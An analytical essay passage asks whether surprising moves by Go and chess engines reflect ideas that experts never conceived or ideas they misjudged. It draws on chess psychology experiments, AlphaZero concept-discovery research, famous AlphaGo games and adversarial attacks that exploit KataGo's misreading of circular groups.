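The type of move was familiar. In *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (2016), the journalist Cade Metz writes that the move might have made sense in another situation but was unexpected at that place and time. In the forum thread on the game, Robert Jasiek thought that the former world champion Takemiya Masaki, known for building enormous areas in the centre, would have approved. Jasiek recalled Takemiya playing on the sixth line to reduce an opponent's position, even though this gave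 the opponent territory on the fourth. AlphaGo offered Lee the same trade. However, Jasiek named no particular games, and AlphaGo's move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line rather than a reduction on the sixth.

In the forum discussion *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*, the Go writer John Fairbairn says that Takemiya's ideas seem to agree with AlphaGo's, yet nearly all professionals preferred to take territory. They had watched Takemiya, a world champion, play for the centre and had decided not to follow him. They must have known that territory on the fourth line is sometimes worth conceding for central influence, but they thought it seldom was.

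Fairbairn also warns against relying on what professionals remember. Chang Hao, a leading Chinese professional, said he had learned that an attachment against a common corner formation was a move for handicap games, or an expedient for settling stones in a difficult position. But Fairbairn found more than 1,000 games with the move in a database of professional play, going back to Hashimoto Utaro in the 1930s. So when professionals say that nobody plays shoulder hits on the fifth line, they may be repeating what their teachers told them. A count of such moves in games from before 2016, with the commentaries on them, would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection.

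The best explanation for this evidence is that an old judgement kept players from considering the move. They had learned that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much, so they didn't look for one, and when AlphaGo played one, they first judged it by that rule. Players had probably not thought of P10 in this position, but they knew the type of move and misjudged it. This explanation is weakened by its reliance on Silver's account of what players learn, which dates from 2020. A Go manual from before the match would be better proof that they had learned the rule.

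The case for novelty is stronger for how the move worked with AlphaGo's earlier ones. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, traces this combination back to move 13, when AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where he says professionals always extend first, and played at the top. At move 15 it played a peep that players usually save for much later. In his account, move 29 and then the shoulder hit at move 37 made "the whole thing work", and AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory there. *O Meien on AlphaGo*, a forum summary of a professional's analysis, likewise calls the connectedness of AlphaGo's play in this game deep and strategically new.

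AlphaGo chose its moves one at a time, though in the finished game they can easily look like a single plan. When it played move 13, it need not have foreseen the shoulder hit at move 37. It only had to rate positions more highly if moves like that would later be good in them, and professionals may have undervalued those positions. O Meien's reaction to move 13 supports this. He considered it perfectly reasonable to leave the bottom when a certain stone was not yet on the board, but was astonished that AlphaGo did so with that stone already there.

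## What grandmasters consider, reject and learn

The commentators on move 37 left no record of the moves they had considered before AlphaGo played it. Chess psychologists collect such records by asking players to think aloud while they choose a move. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who published a study of chess thinking in 1946, observed that choosing well depends partly on foreseeing possible actions and partly on evaluating where they lead.

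### A familiar solution that hides a better one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave 34 strong players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position where White had two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, which young players learn early. White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the king's escape square, and a knight delivers mate on the fifth move. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Both began with the same queen check, so players had to picture a later position to see the difference.

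Everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a quicker one. When players failed to find one, the researchers showed them a second position, with one black bishop moved so that only the shorter mate still worked.

| Level | Players | Found the shorter mate | Found it in the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not needed |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
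| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% |

The players who failed had almost certainly not thought of the shorter mate, because nobody who saw the whole line could have ranked it below a longer one. Some may have considered its key queen move without seeing that it forced mate. They all had the knowledge to find the shorter mate, since they found it in the second position. They typically searched for 8 or 9 seconds before settling for the smothered mate, about as long as the 7 to 10 seconds the successful players needed.

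Moving the bishop is much like forbidding a player's usual move, and the result shows how such an experiment can mislead. Removing the smothered mate allowed these players to notice the shorter mate, which they then chose. Someone who saw only their choices would have concluded that they had already known the shorter mate and misjudged it.

Pertti Saariluoma had found a similar effect in 1990 with two matched groups of six players. According to Bilalić and colleagues, only 11 percent of the first group's solutions were the best one, because a familiar but inferior solution was also available. When Saariluoma removed the familiar solution for the second group, the figure was 69 percent.

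To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the second position straight away. International masters did about as well when the smothered mate was available as players rated 600 points lower did when it wasn't. Over a whole game, a player rated 600 points above an opponent should expect to score 97 percent.

They also showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. These experts predicted that 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find it, but the true figures were 18 and 0 percent. One expert said no master would miss it. This is a reason to distrust confident claims about what strong players would or wouldn't have thought of, including claims about famous engine moves.

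Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. To find out how it works, the same researchers tracked the eyes of a new group of candidate masters (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*). The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. They spent little time on the four squares that mattered only for the shorter one. The first idea had narrowed their search without their realising it, and none of them found the shorter mate.

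The effect also continued after its cause was gone. Players who had failed on the first position took 78 seconds to solve the second, while comparable players who had not seen the first took 37 seconds.

An adequate first move seems to keep players from finding a better one because, unlike a bad move, it doesn't prompt them to look elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used problems in which the best move was in a different region of the board from the familiar one. When the familiar move was good but not best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, while some experts gradually looked away and found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it. Similarly, a professional Go player who loses a fifth of a point with an ordinary opening move gets no sign that a better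 one existed.

What comes to mind first probably depends on memory. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues, who compared experts with an average rating of 2,238 with intermediate players averaging 1,786. A larger share of the experts' glances went to pieces relevant to the best move, and the difference appeared within the first five places they looked. So experts start to form the set of moves they consider before they can have done much deliberate reasoning. This works well when the best move resembles something the player remembers, which may not be true of an engine's strangest moves.

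In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues used more ordinary problems and gave 36 players five minutes to find the best move. In one problem, a familiar knight check won at least a rook for a knight, but giving up the queen for a pawn forced mate in three. On the four harder problems, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. Half the time, the strongest group saw the best move immediately, without noticing the familiar move first. Otherwise, they nearly always found it a few seconds later.

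Grandmasters thus resist the effect much better than slightly weaker players, which makes it harder to believe that the whole elite missed good moves for this reason. But the hidden solutions were short tactics of a kind grandmasters have met many times, and Bilalić and colleagues think this greater experience is why the strongest players found them. That experience would not help them find a plan that nobody had ever played.

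### A plan that players named and rejected

The third experiment was about strategy. Bilalić and colleagues gave twelve specialists in one opening, including five grandmasters, three similar positions with ten minutes for each. In the first position, Black's best plan began by advancing a pawn to g5. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which made this plan bad. All twelve knew this rule and solved both positions. In the third position, the bishop was still on that square, but a white knight had also moved, and the plan was good again.

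Four of the five grandmasters solved the third position. The fifth and all seven weaker players failed. Most of the twelve had mentioned the right plan but discarded it because they thought it was bad, so in this experiment players misjudged a move they had considered. The successful grandmasters also disliked the alternatives, so they returned to the plan, examined it more closely and saw what the other changes had done.

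The order of the positions encouraged the mistake, since the players had rejected the same plan for good reason a few minutes earlier. Players learn rules in much the same way outside the laboratory, where they see that a plan fails in some positions and later meet an exception that looks almost identical.

So players failed to think of a short tactical win but thought of a strategic plan and rejected it. The engine moves that made headlines were mostly strategic, and Wu says there was nothing critical to calculate around move 37. This is only weak evidence for misjudgement, because the researchers used a single test position. They also built it around a plan that every participant already knew, so the experiment could not have revealed a plan that players could not think of.

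If misjudgement is the problem, it matters how well players test their own ideas. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) studied this by comparing master-level players with novices. They analysed 57 usable recordings of five players from each group thinking aloud about six positions. According to BioEd Online, the positions came from the middle of a game, gave both sides equal chances and had no obvious next move. Cowley used Fritz 8, then one of the strongest chess programs, to score the lines the players considered.

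Novices concentrated on replies that suited their plans, and so convinced themselves that bad moves were good. Masters more readily found the replies that refuted their plans, and usually predicted correctly when a move would weaken their position. Byrne's explanation was that grandmasters "think about what their opponents will do much more".

This skill protects players from overrating a move they want to play. The engines exposed the opposite error, underrating a good move. Skill at finding refutations may make that error more likely, because a player who quickly spots a strong reply can reject a move before finding out that the reply isn't strong enough. Regan first reacted to move 37 this way. Cowley and Byrne's finding doesn't show how often masters do this.

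### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

In all these experiments the researchers chose solutions that strong players could find. Testing whether an engine has ideas that humans lack requires problems made from the engine's own ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues made such problems in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023). They looked for "superhuman knowledge", by which they meant either knowledge that people don't have or new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have. Finding it therefore wouldn't show whether people had never thought of a move or had thought of it and misjudged it.

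They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction inside AlphaZero's network. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The direction, called a concept vector, assigns a weight to each number in a layer's list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find a vector, Schut and colleagues start from a position and let AlphaZero search. They take the line of play it prefers and an inferior line from the same search, and discard the pair if the two are about equally good. Let z⁺(t) be the layer's numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the numbers after t moves of the inferior one. They then look for the weights v that

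minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t.

The concept must therefore be at least as present in the preferred line as in the inferior one at every step. If the preferred line works by preventing something, the inequality reverses. Keeping the sum of the weights small forces most of them to zero, so the vector contains little irrelevant information.

In a layer with only three numbers, the preferred line might give (5, 2, 1) after one move and the inferior line (3, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the condition because they give scores of 5 and 3, but so do the weights (0, 0, −1), which give −1 and −4. One comparison leaves too many possible vectors, especially in the layers that Schut and colleagues chose, which have 16,384 numbers. They therefore add inferior lines that branch off later, after one move of the preferred line, after two, and so on, and require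 the vector to satisfy the condition for all of them.

They searched for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These versions differed only in what the program had learned near the end of its training. Many of the resulting vectors were still useless or represented concepts people already knew, so the vectors then had to pass two filters.

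The teachability filter tests whether training a weaker player on some examples of a concept helps it with others. The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. Schut and colleagues trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

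The novelty filter tests whether a concept vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues ran both sets of games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild the vector from each set of directions separately, using the same number from each. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones for every number they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

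The grandmasters in the study therefore saw a small selection of ideas that another network had already learned easily. Their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can absorb.

### What the rank comparison can show

Before looking for individual concepts, Schut and colleagues checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games didn't. They collected 17,184 positions from the two sets of games and computed the rank of the lists of numbers these positions produced at several layers of the network. The rank is the number of independent lists, meaning lists that can't be built by scaling and adding the others. They use it as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

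At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. At layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, it was 6,771 against 6,544. More varied positions in AlphaZero's games don't seem to explain the difference, because the rank of the raw input was slightly lower for its games, at 728 against 730. The extra variety appears only after the network has processed the positions.

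The rank difference of 412 at layer 19, about 5 percent, doesn't mean that AlphaZero had 412 concepts unknown to people, because one concept may involve many directions and some directions may correspond to nothing a player would call an idea. AlphaZero's set of directions could also have the higher rank and still lack some of the human ones. The network learned from its own games, so it may make finer distinctions in positions like those than in positions from human play.

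A more basic limitation for the dispute over surprising moves is that game records leave out ideas that players knew but always rejected. The rank comparison and the novelty filter would therefore both count such ideas as new.

Other studies of what networks represent leave the same ambiguity. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be read accurately from the program's network, although it never saw a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien". These representations may well contain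 ideas that people don't have, or the deeper layers may have already used the familiar ideas and kept only what is needed to pick a move. Reading a network can't settle this, which is why the experiment with grandmasters is valuable.

### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. There were three phases, each lasting hours. The players first solved one set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

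An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44 percent, which is 7 out of 16. Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

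All four grandmasters improved, but it's hard to say how much of this was luck. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Across the thirteen concepts there were eight gains, two losses and a net improvement of 11 puzzles, and with those results the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than two and a half times that minimum. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives weaker evidence of improvement. If scores on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

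The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a dozen unusual solutions may itself have taught the players to look for unusual moves. They think such experienced players are less likely to be affected, because they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. Researchers could test this by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and comparing the gains. Schut and colleagues made this comparison when the students were earlier versions of AlphaZero.

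Even a large and certain improvement would fit both explanations of surprising moves, because players could have learned from the examples either an idea they had never thought of or that an idea they had always rejected works. And since "correct" meant AlphaZero's choice, players could also improve by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose when another move is about as good.

### Which moves the grandmasters had thought of

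The players' accounts are more useful here than their scores. The players wrote down how they had thought about each puzzle and, according to the preprint, ranked their candidate moves. These lists are about the closest anyone has come to recording which moves a grandmaster considers in a position chosen because an engine's idea works there.

Some comments in the preprint suggest that players never thought of certain moves. One player wrote that an idea "didn't occur to me". The player who listed three moves but not AlphaZero's central bishop move also seems not to have thought of it.

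In other cases, grandmasters clearly rejected the move. One considered 18.a4, a pawn move on the left-hand edge of the board, and decided against it. In some puzzles, the player named AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

Both kinds of failure occur among the best players in the world, with the same engine and the same task, but nobody can say how often each occurs. Counting the puzzles in which AlphaZero's move was on the list but not at the top would give the answer, at least for these four players. Schut and colleagues have the lists but can't release individual answers for privacy reasons. The comments they published are a selection, so they aren't a reliable guide to the ratio.

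After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmasters mostly approved, describing ideas as "clever", "something new" and "very nice" but "hard to spot". Under the showing test, this points to unconceived ideas. But the grandmasters knew the moves came from AlphaZero, saw no decoys, and saw each move together with its continuation, so we can't tell whether they would have liked the moves alone. Another comment, that a position was very complicated and it wasn't easy to understand what to do, suggests that seeing the solution didn't always help.

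### A bishop move with a queen sacrifice behind it

One puzzle shows that a move can be ordinary while the plan behind it is new. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, putting a bishop on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop with a pawn, 9...h6, and the bishop retreats with 10.Be3 to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

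The position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move in both cases, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In effect, White has given Black a free move. The idea behind AlphaZero's play is that this move harms Black, because it weakens the king's shelter on the side where Black is about to castle.

The consequences appear a few moves later:

1. Black castles, and White captures on d4 with a knight (11.Nxd4). Black recaptures with a pawn, and White's queen takes that pawn (12.Qxd4).
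2. Black's knight jumps to g4, which opens a bishop's line of attack on the queen.
3. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4).
4. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop (14.Bxd4).

White has given up a queen, worth nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, worth about six. White then keeps developing pieces against a king that never quite becomes safe, though there is no quick checkmate. White stands better with Black's pawn on h6 but would be lost without it.

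Chess players often provoke a pawn move to create a weakness, and every grandmaster has seen queen sacrifices, although most such sacrifices aim at an immediate gain. Schut and colleagues think the new part is how White connects the two ideas, provoking a small weakness because it will make a long-term queen sacrifice work four moves later. In the terms used earlier for Go moves, 9.Bg5 is a known type of move that serves a possibly unconceived plan.

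But the example doesn't rule out misjudgement. Schut and colleagues don't report whether the grandmaster considered 9.Bg5. A player could have thought of it, seen that the bishop would be driven back to e3, and dismissed it as pointless, missing the plan behind it. Another could have found the plan but misjudged where it led, stopping at the loss of the queen because nine points for six is a bad trade. Showing grandmasters the bishop move first, and the continuation only after they had given an opinion, would have distinguished these two cases.

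Another puzzle for the same concept also involved a familiar move with an unfamiliar purpose. AlphaZero played 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move, and the grandmaster missed the idea. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster found ordinary reasons for the move, which kept a black knight out of e4 and protected a pawn, but called the follow-up "not natural". In the follow-up, White pushes a pawn from in front of its own king and lets Black take it. This gains space and open lines but loses material and makes the king less safe.

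This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of the four afterwards. That is some evidence that a player can learn the connection from examples, without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They also measured how it related to human-labelled concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. A grandmaster would recognise all of these ideas as ordinary chess, so the novelty must be in combining them or in knowing when to apply them.

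Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more easily from one side of the board to the other. In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Schut and colleagues say most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which they say is the only way to keep an advantage. A player focused on the king will probably never consider this, much as the candidate masters kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate. Even one who does may reject it, because it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise.

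Some of these rejections may be sensible, because grandmasters play to beat a particular opponent with limited strength, time and energy, while AlphaZero trained to play the best move.

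## Moves that the engines themselves missed

Engines also miss good moves, either by hardly searching them or by misjudging their value. Researchers have to infer from notes and eye movements which of these errors a grandmaster made. An engine's errors are easier to diagnose because it records how often it visited each move and the average value it gave that move.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo, playing Black, had a strong position for the first half of game four. Lee then played move 78, a wedge at L11, and AlphaGo answered at K10. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. Redmond, commentating in English, called the wedge "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

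AlphaGo had probably barely examined the wedge before Lee played it. Google DeepMind gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37, and the search formula delays the first visit to a move with a probability that low. This is only an inference, because DeepMind's statements include no visit count.

AlphaGo could no longer overlook the wedge once it was on the board, but it made its mistake on the next move, as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on Twitter. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his explanation that the value network's output was about 70 percent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

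Players soon found a better reply to Lee Sedol's wedge. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon argued that AlphaGo, playing Black, should have played L10 instead of K10. Uberdude suggested that AlphaGo answered badly because it hadn't expected the wedge and so had little stored analysis of it. AlphaGo spent only its usual minute or so on the reply. yoyoma doubted that more time would have helped, because AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances didn't fall until move 87.

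I think yoyoma's argument is stronger. AlphaGo searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position that already contained its mistake, and the value network still favoured Black. By then it was evaluating the actual board, so its error must have come from misjudging the position rather than from failing to look at the wedge.

The 70 percent estimate at move 79 is harder to interpret. If L10 would have kept Black ahead, a high estimate was reasonable until AlphaGo played K10. AlphaGo could have chosen K10 after either overlooking L10 or misjudging it, since Hassabis didn't say how often the search had visited L10 or how it had valued the move.

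An Younggil, a professional, said he hadn't seen L10 while watching the game. Uberdude found this odd, because L10 was his own first instinct. It is an atari, a threat to capture a stone on the next move, and even beginners look for those. Another player wondered whether An had dismissed L10 rather than overlooked it.

The wedge doesn't seem to work against best play. Michael Redmond reached this conclusion after reviewing the game, Garlock (2016) reported the next day in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. At the time, senior members of DeepMind's team were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake. In AI Sensei's review, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the wedge.

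If Lee was losing whatever he played, all his moves led to the same result under perfect play, so none was strictly better than another. Solomon still considered the wedge Lee's best move because it created the complications most likely to produce a mistake. AlphaGo's failure to foresee the wedge would not have mattered if it had then found the right reply.

### A problem from 1713

Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* gives a clearer comparison, because people and engines missed different moves in the same position. Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled the collection in 1713. In problem 120, Black plays first and the solver must find the best result for both sides. It contains huge trades, races between large groups that one point can decide, and early choices whose effects appear up to 100 moves later. Players have spent many years on it and published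 books about it.

Ordinary engines failed almost completely on the problem. According to a 2019 account of KataGo's work on it, published by the trading firm Jane Street, the unusual shapes made engines miss many of the key moves, and the fights required such precision that their general knowledge of Go was little help. Both their policy and their judgement therefore failed, in the kind of sharp fighting where engines are weakest.

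KataGo's developers then trained it on this problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors. About 70 percent of its practice games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. The developers also set komi in each position to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so that a single point could decide the game. Otherwise, finding the best score would have mattered little once one side was winning.

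During the week, KataGo's top choice kept changing among lines that people already knew. It settled on the "guzumi" only in the last few days. That move was one of the strangest human analysts had found, and it was part of their main line.

This is weaker evidence that KataGo found the move independently than it may seem. Only about a sixth of the practice games on the problem began from its opening position. The rest began from later positions, taken from human solutions or from KataGo's preferred lines. The developers didn't tell KataGo which moves people thought best, but some games may have started with the guzumi already on the board. KataGo could then have learned that the resulting position was good before its policy proposed the move. Jane Street leaves open whether an engine trained only from the opening position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck.

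KataGo also proposed three new moves along the main line. People had tentatively believed that Black would win by 3 points, but with these moves White seemed to win by 2, or at least by 1. Redmond helped with a preliminary analysis, and early human study seemed to support the new moves. Nobody knows whether earlier analysts had considered and rejected these moves, so they may have been never thought of or misjudged.

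Part of the uncertainty about the score came from the rules. The problem uses Japanese scoring, which KataGo didn't support at the time and which often differs by a point from the method KataGo used. In *KataGo's Bad-Shape Move in the Left Centre* (Redecker, 2022), the base result is a White win by 1, but one side variation ends with White ahead by 2. Thomas Redecker had worked on the problem before KataGo and advised on its training.

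A White win by 1 is the best current answer to the problem, but a better move could still change it. Even after its special training, KataGo gave badly wrong estimates in a few lines, and in some it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move. A forum member whose signature links to Redecker's site calls the problem "really solved by KataGo", which is too strong if "solved" means what it does for chess endgames.

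### Groups that form a circle

The most serious known weakness in Go engines involves groups of stones that form a closed loop. A player with a few months' experience can often see when such a group is in danger, but KataGo could rate it as safe even though its input included the whole group.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers found a way to exploit this. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. Its first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and the researchers stopped this with a hand-written rule. They then trained another adversary against the protected engine, and it learned to exploit circular groups.

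The adversary played poor moves early on and let KataGo build a large lead. KataGo surrounded one of the adversary's groups with a circle of its own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounded the circle from outside and captured it. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or steps of search, per move, and still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million.

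The adversary beat KataGo, which had beaten professionals, but it lost to amateurs, including an inexperienced member of the research team. On a public server it ranked at about the level of a novice. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program. He also beat the program after giving it nine handicap stones.

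In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before its group was captured, often until one move before. Any move seemed to win, so the search had little basis for preferring the one that would save the group. Even after many visits to that move, the search would have rated it about the same as the others.

To test the network's judgement directly, the researchers also took a position with a circular group and changed the colour of a stone or two to break the circle. In one position built for the test, this didn't change the score, which groups could survive, or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The researchers used the network without search, so the difference can't have come from examining different moves.

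Wu hypothesises that the network overcounts a circular group's liberties, the empty points next to the group that an opponent must fill to capture it. The network has to estimate these liberties to judge whether the group is safe. As information about them travels round the circle, the same liberties may be counted again each time it returns to its starting point. A group with five liberties could then appear to have ten or fifteen, and the network would rate it very safe even when it was about to be captured.

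More search sometimes corrected the mistake. In ten games that KataGo lost, Pelrine identified the last position in which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten; with 500,000, it chose a correct one in eight. A longer search can reach the capture, so KataGo no longer relies on its network to estimate whether the group is safe. But in five positions from games against a stronger adversary, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

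People had known for some time that KataGo misjudged these groups. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, says he tested other engines when the weakness was first found, around 2020 or 2021, and that they shared it. However, nobody knew that an opponent could reliably bring about such positions, and apparently nobody had thought of a plan to exploit the weakness. The researchers learned of it only after training their adversary.

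### What retraining repaired

In December 2022 Wu added circular positions to KataGo's training. He chose the examples by hand, including pairs in which similar groups had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 percent of practice games began from these examples. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win when KataGo used a moderate amount of search.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired network. Using a slightly different circular attack, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97.3 to 56 percent, so the additional training seems to have specialized it in exploiting the new network's remaining errors.

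Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. KataGo's developer had continued to add troublesome positions to its training, so they attacked a newer version from May 2024. They also trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat it, and then it learned to beat the adversary. They also built an engine with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to see whether the usual design was responsible.

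| Engine under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the rise from 17.5 to 56 percent doesn't mean KataGo got worse. All these attacks still used circular groups.

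Retraining worked against attacks the engine had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, each new version quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 percent of the time, given a modest search. But a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the final defender, won 81 percent of games when the defender searched with 512 visits. It won only 4 percent when the defender used 4,096.

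To a person, the new attacks looked much like the old ones. The circle might be longer, or the group inside it smaller, but this hardly changed how hard it was to defend. If KataGo had learned the general idea that a circle of stones can be captured like any other group, it should have handled the new attacks too. It seems instead to have learned corrections for particular kinds of circle.

The transformer's failure suggests that the usual network design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' online summary of this work, KataGo's developer similarly says that circular groups are rare in self-play but vary enormously, and that what the network learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough.

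The error therefore began as a failure to explore during training and became a failure of judgement during play.

Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, unrelated to circular groups. Their "gift" adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made that capture illegal. KataGo's developer calls this a blind spot of both the policy and the value estimate. When he changed the repetition rule, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had not learned that the rule mattered there. The error lasts only two or three moves, which makes it easier for search to correct than errors involving circular groups.

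凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported that Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that people could beat top engines by pretending to be hopeless players and making chaotic moves, even after giving the engine nine stones. This resembles Pelrine's method, but Ke Jie didn't mention circular groups or say which engines he meant. He was sure that he would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known the trick, which nobody can now test. KataGo's developers continue to collect such failures, and Morse told Lantz that they like to train the engine on positions it misreads.

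### Separate records of looking and judging

When an engine fails to play a good move, its policy gives the probability the move had before the search, and the visit count shows how often the search explored it. Someone can then play the move on the board and have the engine evaluate the new position. The engine overlooked the move if it had hardly visited it but now rates the position highly, and misjudged it if it still rates the position badly after thousands of visits.

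This is the showing test without its main difficulties. A network's evaluation isn't swayed by a suspicion that an expert chose the move, so the test needs no decoys. The network also carries nothing over from the previous position, unlike the chess players Bilalić and colleagues tested.

A low visit count alone can be misleading, because a first evaluation that was too low may have turned the search away from a good move. Checking for this requires both the move's value after the first visit and its final average.

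The best test uses positions whose true result is known. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) compared KataGo with a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of its matches against this solver. For some of its mistakes, Husna tracked the policy's probabilities and how the visits and estimated chance of winning changed during the search.

In some positions an engine chose a correct move after a short search and a wrong one after a longer search. It can't have overlooked the correct move, because it had already ranked that move first. Its evaluation must have become less accurate as it searched. A person who did the same might remember only the final choice, and an observer could easily conclude that the better move had never occurred to them.

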